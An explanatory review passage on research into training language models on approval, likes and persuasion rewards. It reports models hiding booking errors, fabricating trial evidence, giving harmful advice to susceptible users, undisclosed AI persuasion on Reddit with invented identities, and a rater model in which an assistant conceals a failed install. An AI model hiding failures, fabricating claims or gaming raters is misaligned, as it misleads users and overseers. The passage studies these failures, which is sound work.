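Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where lower scores are better. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer, and the other how much its comments on a poem or argument shift when the user claims to like or dislike it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

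| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original. This makes sense because the test questions don't include notes about a gullible user, so nothing in them triggers the bad behaviour. The booking model's scores didn't change, since the questions don't test whether a chatbot lies about restaurant reservations.

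The row for added safety data is more worrying. The researchers mixed examples from public safety datasets into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs, to try to prevent harmful behaviour. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but all three scores were better than the original model's, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

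The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations before training and veto any that looked harmful. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and they failed in two ways.

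In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful examples, yet the model could still learn to produce harmful answers. The remaining examples were borderline. If users still rated the more permissive ones higher, the model may have learned that permissiveness raises ratings and become more permissive than any of the examples it was trained on.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the false confirmations, but the model started talking users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. When the system returned an error, the model didn't mention it. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a whole weekend. The researchers had explicitly instructed the filter to treat hiding errors from the user as deception, but it still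 struggled to catch this behavior. Customers would also struggle to notice it, whereas they would discover a false booking when they arrived at the restaurant.

### Competing for sales, votes and likes

Williams and colleagues wrote a preference for bad responses into the susceptible users' instructions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave their simulated audience no such preference and tested whether competition alone would make a model less honest.

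In three separate tasks, a model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model was instructed to stay faithful to the source, but also to make a candidate's statement as compelling as possible and to try to get the most likes for a post.

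For each source, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20, using character descriptions from a dialogue dataset. The two descriptions that El and Zou print are of film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. It's unclear how well these characters represent real buyers of products like smartwatch cases.

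El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. Text feedback added training to predict what each of the 20 characters had written about the two versions, so that the model could learn why one had won. Both methods usually helped. The best result outside sales came from Qwen, whose posts after text feedback beat its original posts 57.5% of the time.

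GPT-4o then checked each text for particular kinds of bad behaviour. These automated checks, which the study calls probes, flagged the following percentages of texts:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
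| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

The study's most striking headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is the rise in Qwen's rate from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The increase is real, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's rate fell under both training methods.

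The opposite results make sense if one treats choosing the better of two texts as best-of-N with N = 2, which increases whatever features the winners tend to have. Invented numbers must have been more common in winning posts than in losing ones for Qwen, and less common for Llama, so competition does not necessarily favor dishonesty.

Some of the other headline figures pair results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales, from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama after text feedback. In the model with the 6.3% sales increase, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes is from Llama, but the accompanying increases in disinformation and populism are from Qwen. Qwen's sales pitches hardly became more successful, so its extra misrepresentation can't have been a trade-off for higher sales.

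### What the probes count

The "disinformation" probe looked for any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, which is less serious than the label suggests. In El and Zou's example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post puts the number at 80. The probe would rightly flag that change, but it would also flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a completely false story without numbers. The populism probe looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which human politicians also use, often sincerely.

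El and Zou checked each probe against human labels on 20 examples. Four of the probes agreed with the humans on 18, and the one for unsafe encouragement agreed on 16. Half the examples were positive, whereas most of these behaviours were rare in the experiment, so even a low rate of false positives could distort the results. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of honest sales pitches, those mistakes could account for all the misrepresentation found in Qwen's pitches before training, and a check of ten honest pitches would probably not reveal the problem. A constant error rate wouldn't explain an increase after training, but GPT-4o might make more of these mistakes when the writing is more enthusiastic.

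El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, training improved win rates by at least as much as it had with the original audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The rate of bad behaviour fell in 7 of 20 comparisons, compared with 2 of 20 for the original audience. So the models could become more popular without becoming worse on every measure, and which measures got worse depended on the audience.

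### Learning from comments that people liked

Researchers who use real likes don't have to simulate an audience. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) collected about 2.8 million comments on Brazilian climate videos for *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the most-liked tenth of a set of comments and another on randomly chosen ones.

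The researchers scored each generated comment by counting the likes on the most similar real comment, without posting the generated ones on YouTube. For comments expressing emotion, the average was 7.25 likes for the model trained on popular comments and 2.20 for the other model. The first model therefore wrote comments resembling popular ones, as it had learned to do. But we don't know whether Brazilians would have liked them, especially since they were less similar to their nearest real matches than the other model's comments were.

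Text alone can predict some of what people like. A Portuguese language model picked the more popular of two random comments 88% of the time. But its accuracy fell to 49% when the two comments were about the same length, so it may mostly have been picking the longer one. Other models were right on up to 76% of those similar-length pairs.

Dong and colleagues, who were worried about automated climate denial, showed that a fine-tuned model can write it. They didn't measure whether training on likes makes comments less accurate. They estimated that comments denying climate change would get fewer likes than comments accepting it (1.91 versus 3.23). Training on more extreme denial raised the estimate for denying comments to 2.37.

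### A juror with a fixed list of evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger Qwen model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made fabrication easier to measure because any evidence the prosecutor cited that was not on the list was invented. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

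After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the juror's figure by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73% when the prosecutor had trained against a neutral juror. An audience that is harder to convince honestly may therefore lead to more lies, at least if it can't check them.

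The strategies associated with larger changes of belief included logical argument as well as misrepresentation and invented evidence. The reward didn't depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find.

Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. When the researchers showed the models their own invented claims and asked whether they were true, the models got worse at identifying them as training went on. Teaching a model to recognise fabrications fixed this but barely reduced its use of dishonest strategies. Penalising each use of these strategies cut their use by more than half, though the model's persuasiveness also improved less. A single model acted as the juror, identified the dishonest strategies and applied the penalty, so some of the improvement may come from tricks it doesn't detect.

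### From simulated raters to people

Of these researchers, only El and Zou showed a trained model's output to human judges. They recruited 40 people online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. The participants compared 49 pairs of sales texts and said which text in each pair would make them more likely to buy the product. One text was by the original Llama model and the other by the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained version's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%.

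The reported p-value of about 0.00016 assumes that all 925 choices were independent, but each person made about 24 of them and everyone in a group saw the same pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger. More importantly, the check suggests that a model can learn from simulated shoppers how to appeal to real ones, but it doesn't show that real shoppers preferred the texts *because* they were misleading, or that training on real shoppers would have made misrepresentation more common. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims. A customer who receives a plastic watch case after reading that it was silicone can return it and leave a bad review, but the simulation ended at the purchase.

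Williams and colleagues' simulation shows even less about how often real users would reward harmful advice, because they wrote that reward into it. In it, the booking system always fails and skipping medication always feels wonderful. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible conditions, and they didn't try to estimate how common it would be. This seems fair, and the 2% result strengthens their argument, because it means that only a few people need to reward bad advice. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which real people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, suggest that such people exist, at least when the advice is less harmful than encouragement to take heroin.

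Williams and colleagues also noticed that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from the few companies known to optimise for user feedback. One was Chai Research, which had used predicted engagement to choose its chatbot's replies. Nobody has shown that optimising for feedback caused the harm, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable users anyway.

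The experiments probably differed in severity largely because they applied different amounts of optimisation pressure. El and Zou chose between two texts and trained once. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst sixteenths and repeated the process for several rounds, with users who wanted harmful answers. The small changes in *Moloch's Bargain* therefore don't establish an upper limit on the effect, and the heroin advice doesn't show what is typical.

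All the trained models had at most 27 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. We can't tell from these experiments whether a stronger model would be better at resisting a bad reward or better at exploiting it. Some evidence suggests that capability alone doesn't make models honest in competition. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed each other, and the researchers didn't try to provoke bad behaviour. A classifier labelled 12.6% of the agents' 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, and the more capable models were no less likely to send such emails.

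## Rewarding AI systems for changing people's minds

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI models argue with users of r/ChangeMyView and counted how many of the comments won a delta. They didn't tell the users they were arguing with AI. The users were a more realistic audience than a simulated juror because they had posted their own opinions and asked others to challenge them. But the experiment broke the forum's rules, and nobody checked whether the winning arguments were true.

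### The Zurich experiment

The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the method. The researchers left out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack, and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

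For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. This is best-of-N with N = 16, scored by one model's judgment of which reply is better. The winning reply was posted to the forum after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478.

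| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

Knowing the poster's likely age and politics made almost no difference. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, so other readers liked the comments too.

The human baseline covers direct replies to a post and counts a reply as a success if it led to a delta at any point in the conversation that followed. This gives humans a higher success rate than counting every comment on the forum, since only about 1% of comments win a delta. The baseline still includes many hasty, low-effort replies, so the researchers also compared the AI accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised condition had a higher success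 rate than about 99% of these users, and than about 98% of those who had already earned 30 deltas.

Speed is another possible explanation. Early challengers tend to do better on the forum, and the AI accounts usually replied within the first half hour. The Zurich team says its results held after controlling for the time between post and comment. That control only partly accounts for the order of replies, since a popular post can get ten replies in 15 minutes.

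The deleted posts are harder to dismiss, because they made up 55% of the total. Moderators remove posts when the posters show no sign of reconsidering, so the posts that survived probably came from more persuadable people. The researchers don't explain whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. If they didn't, the comparison favours the AI. If the three groups were about equal in size and every comment on a deleted post had failed, the overall AI success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, still more than twice the baseline. The models very probably beat the typical human reply, but the abstract's figure of "three to six times" is less certain than it looks.

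None of this is evidence about accuracy. The researchers report no fact-checks, and they knew or should have known that some of the comments were false. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Readers on an anonymous forum can't check such claims, and they aren't foolish to give weight to a survivor's experience. We don't know if the invented identities won extra deltas, though storytelling had made little difference among human comments.

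### Consent and the decision not to publish

The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in late April 2025. The researchers had told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces their instructions to the profiling model, in which they stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although the users had done neither.

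The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator. It also told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

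Others were much harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company was preparing "formal legal demands". The Decoder reported that the moderators feared publication would encourage more experiments of this kind. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

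The abstract is therefore the main record of the results, and the team wrote it while the experiment was still running. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the final total at 1,783 AI comments, presumably including follow-up replies. According to the abstract, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, Reddit says it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Both may be true, since Reddit can see account data that its users can't.

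### Choosing the reply that will change a mind

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes a much larger study, which had participants' consent and checked the facts. It consisted of three experiments with British adults who knew that they might be talking to an AI model. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

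The study covered 19 models, 707 political positions and 466,769 factual claims. It had 42,357 different participants, a very large sample for this kind of research. The higher reported figure of 76,977 counts people more than once if they took part in several experiments.

This measures persuasion better than a delta does. It records small changes, it has a control group, and the first experiment included a follow-up, which found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. But like a delta, it counts a move towards a bad policy the same as a move towards a good one.

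The second experiment tested two ways of making models more persuasive, imitation and selection. For imitation, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For selection, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, and used it as a reward model. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies (20 in the third experiment) and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

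The researchers tested two open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, using imitation, selection, both or neither. With neither, the models moved opinions by an average of 7.3 points.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by predicted belief change | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

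Selection increased persuasion by almost a third. It also led to about one more inaccurate claim in every 45, a real but small loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, enough to match or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group without much money could make a freely available model as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the previous year.

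Selection helped commercial models much less. It had no measurable effect on them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so having the reward model pick the best of 20 achieves less. The researchers also think they underestimated how much selection can do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions about rhetorical strategy.

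A commercial developer's ordinary training had a bigger effect than any of this. Between August 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o became 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so we can't attribute this to a reward for persuasion or approval. But it does mean that a developer can greatly change a model's persuasiveness and accuracy without setting out to make it persuasive.

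### More claims, more of them wrong

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the models different instructions about how to argue, such as to listen first and argue later, to tell stories, or to appeal to the person's moral values. The most persuasive instruction was to present a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

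The researchers therefore counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but it is based on few instructions and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In a separate analysis, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the different models, instructions and training methods produced.

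The most persuasive models became less accurate when they gave more information. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with 8 and 2 under other instructions.

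A likely explanation is that the model uses its best facts first. A topic such as rail fares has a limited number of solid findings, so a model that has to keep producing evidence will start to get figures wrong and overstate results. If this is right, the errors are a by-product of producing more evidence and don't themselves persuade anyone.

To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Persuasion fell slightly, by 0.73 points, which could easily be due to chance. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones once they accounted for the total number of claims.

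The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test compared two chatbots that were about equally honest. This is good evidence that a few more false claims don't make a chatbot more persuasive. It is poor evidence about large-scale deception, because a model that lied constantly and convincingly might have been more persuasive, or participants might have caught it.

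Information density also leaves much of the reward model's success unexplained. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model presumably picked replies that were better in other ways too, such as answering what the person had just written.

The accuracy figures come from a version of GPT-4o with web search, which scored each claim from 0 to 100. Any claim above 50 counted as accurate. The scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so they should be good enough to compare conditions. But checking claims one at a time can't detect an argument that leaves out everything on the other side.

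The result for lying was different with a simulated audience. In Wei and colleagues' mock trials, false claims went with larger changes in the juror's belief. The setting may explain the difference. A prosecutor with little evidence has few true things left to add, and an invented witness bears directly on the verdict. In an argument about national politics, there is nearly always another true fact available. Another possible explanation is that the juror, a language model, was more credulous than a British adult. If the first explanation is right, rewarding persuasion should do the most damage where the honest case is weak.

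Errors still reach people even when they are only a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. The model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

### Copying winners and selecting winners

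Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from imitation, and in the Zurich study the model fine-tuned on delta-winning comments won about half as many deltas as the generic models. These results might suggest that copying successful arguments doesn't work but selecting them does.

The Zurich comparison isn't clean enough for that. Replies in the generic condition came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned replies all came from GPT-4o. The tournament therefore chose from more varied drafts in the generic condition, and best-of-N selection depends heavily on that variety. With groups of this size, the gap between 9% and 17% is also only about two standard errors. And since every condition used a tournament, the experiment can't show how much selection contributed.

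The effect of imitation probably depends on who wrote the examples. In the Zurich study, the examples came from Reddit users, who were generally less persuasive than the models, so fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o to argue more like a person and less persuasively. In the British study, the examples included conversations by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama model. Imitating a more accurate model could easily explain the 4.89-point gain in accuracy.

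Imitation also copies the parts of a successful example that had nothing to do with its success. Some people change their minds because they were already wavering, and fine-tuning on successes alone provides no way to identify those cases. A reward model is trained on failed conversations as well as successful ones, so it may learn what separates them.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found the reverse pattern. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but further training on preferences, using a method related to direct preference optimisation, added nothing. The starting model had been trained on conspiracy material, and it may have had more to learn from good examples than a model that already argued competently. Preference training on fixed pairs also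 differs from choosing a new reply for each person at each turn. So selection does not always beat imitation, though there is better evidence for selection in live conversation.

Training a model to imitate honest arguments can make it more honest, at least at first. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their prosecutor models on 614 conversations that contained no dishonest or coercive strategies. When GPT-5.4-mini had written the examples, the number of such strategies per trial fell by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one. Then they trained the models to maximise the juror's change of belief, and many of the strategies came back. The models' written reasoning indicated that they could identify the strategies their instructions prohibited, but they used them anyway.

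Models trained only on criminal trials also made up more claims when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice. A company that rewards its chatbot for closing sales therefore can't assume that any increase in made-up claims will be limited to sales.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI used r/ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive its models were, but didn't reward them for being persuasive. According to its 2025 report on the model o3-mini, OpenAI collected existing posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness.

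Using 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated that a randomly chosen reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini would get a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI calls this the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, and would have considered a result well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

The evaluators hadn't written the posts and may not have held the views in them. They judged how persuasive an argument looked, and people can admire an argument without changing their minds. This made the test less realistic than Zurich's, but it didn't require deceiving anyone. The forum's moderators drew the same contrast, pointing out that OpenAI had worked from a downloaded copy of the forum.

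OpenAI treated a high persuasion score as a warning. It rated o3-mini's persuasion risk as medium, and its safeguards included monitoring for influence operations and political misuse. But a developer could use the same kind of data to make a model more persuasive, since a few thousand graded arguments would be enough to start training a reward model for persuasion.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 15 April 2025, removed it. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its report on o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), published the next day, assesses three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity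 and AI self-improvement.

Under the new framework, a tracked risk must meet five criteria, one of which is that the harm is instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual changes in what people believe would probably not qualify. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal and quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView revealed the Zurich experiment less than two weeks later.

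### When accurate arguments persuade

Persuasive AI systems can also be accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81% of all claims were accurate, and the models changed many people's minds. Among open models with identical chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, as one would expect if knowing more helps with both. Persuasion and accuracy conflicted when the researchers pushed specifically for persuasion, through instructions or selection, and in some models that developers had trained in undisclosed ways.

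Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. The Zurich team cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Rewarding changes of mind would favor accuracy in that case because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were wrong, but nobody makes that choice for a general-purpose chatbot.

Newer models are more persuasive than older ones, but not always because they supply more facts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The first of their two experiments compared chatbots with a real campaign video about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college tuition fees. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. The comparison favors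 the chatbots a little, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues reused the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in the British study, but averaged across models it made no clear difference. With it, Claude Sonnet 4's effect rose slightly, from 18.5 points to 19.2, while GPT-4.1's fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. Packing in more information therefore doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Perhaps GPT-4.1 followed the instruction by reciting statistics and stopped responding to the person, though the figures alone can't confirm this. A reward for belief change would at least not push every model to make more claims, and a model that persuades with fewer claims has fewer chances to get one wrong.

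Models can also be trained to persuade honestly, up to a point. When Wei and colleagues combined clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini with a penalty for each bad strategy, the smaller prosecutor used 72% fewer bad strategies and still became 31% more persuasive. With neither the penalty nor the clean examples, its persuasiveness had risen by about 75%. Much of the gain from the unrestricted reward therefore depended on methods that the researchers would not want the model to use.

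A model can mislead without saying anything false. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender chooses what information a rational receiver gets. Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 30% chance that bicycle lanes would speed up traffic, and will vote for them if that estimate reaches 50%. A campaigner can commission any study but must publish the result honestly. She picks a design that always gives a positive result if the lanes work, and gives one three times in seven if they don't.

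The chance of a positive result is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and after a positive result, the chance that the lanes work is 0.3 / 0.6, or exactly 50%. The councillor votes yes. He knows how the study works and reasons perfectly, yet he approves the lanes 60% of the time when they would work only 30% of the time. Without any study he would always have voted no and been wrong 30% of the time. With the study he is still wrong 30% of the time, so all the benefit has gone to the campaigner.

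Cheng and You turned this theory into a training environment, using claims from four collections of human arguments, including Tan and colleagues' r/ChangeMyView data. One model tried to move another, the receiver, towards a claim and was rewarded according to how far the receiver's position shifted. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to persuade about as well as much larger models, and its skill carried over to receivers it hadn't trained against. All the receivers were language models, but forty-five people reviewed 149 of the conversations, and their judgements indicated that the receiver's position had generally shifted in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount.

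The reward has no term for honesty, so a trained model could also succeed by bluffing. A perfect fact-checker would stop the bluffing, but the campaigner's study would still pass because every number in it is correct.

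## When the judge cannot check the answer

Some raters reward agreement because they enjoy it. Others want only the truth but reward errors they can't detect. For example, a neutral reader may reward the invented study of forty cities because they can't tell it from a real one.

The two problems need different remedies. This reader would change his rating if he were told that the study doesn't exist, but someone who liked the comment for taking her side might keep her upvote. Recruiting neutral raters should reduce the bias towards agreement, but those who lack the facts will still miss the made-up study.

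### Hiding a failure from an honest rater

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, modelled a rater who wants good results but sees only part of what an AI system did, such as a log file without the commands behind it. The rater forms a belief from each log about what probably happened and tends to prefer the log with the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these choices therefore favours the behaviour that looks best on average, even if another behaviour is better.

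In one example, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA with any errors shown in the log, or try with error messages suppressed. If the log shows only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure.

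Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides it. The installation works half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. He then values that log at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 6) = −0.2

An honest record of a failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore earns 3.8 points more than admitting it, although it is really 1 point worse. Averaged over successes and failures, the options compare like this:

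| Behaviour | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Training selects the last row. Honesty would earn a higher reward only if the rater were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. If he thought hiding a failure was no worse than the failure itself, he would have to be certain.

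Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. To define it, they measure how far the rater's estimate is off in each direction:

overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

A behaviour shows deceptive inflation if its apparent value and its average overestimation are both higher than those of the truly best behaviour. In the example, average overestimation rises from 0 to 2.4 points.

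A suspicious rater causes a different problem, which they call overjustification. The AI gets the rater to underestimate its work less, but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Suppose CUDA now installs only 30% of the time. Trying it is then worth 0.5 points on average and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the assistant should stop. But if the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, he values stopping at −4.4 points on average. Training then favours trying the install, because the attempt leaves a full record.

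At least one of these failures must occur whenever no behaviour is both the best and the one that looks best to the rater. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The chosen behaviour looks better than the best one but is worse, so the gap between appearance and truth is larger for the chosen behaviour. That gap equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the chosen behaviour must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

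A rater who knew how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right on average. If he knew that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides errors, he would take silence about CUDA as a sign of failure. Real raters see only a few logs from a model that keeps changing, so their suspicions will usually be out of date. A developer could also correct for the rater's beliefs, and in three of four small simulations this led to the best behaviour. In the fourth, the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The correction also requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given log, and nobody knows this for a real product.

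The model is deliberately simple, but it fits the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiments well, because only the chatbot could see the booking system's error message.

### Three minutes to check an answer

A rater can also miss a visible error if finding it takes too long. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paying human evaluators more for correct judgements than for incorrect ones.

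In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

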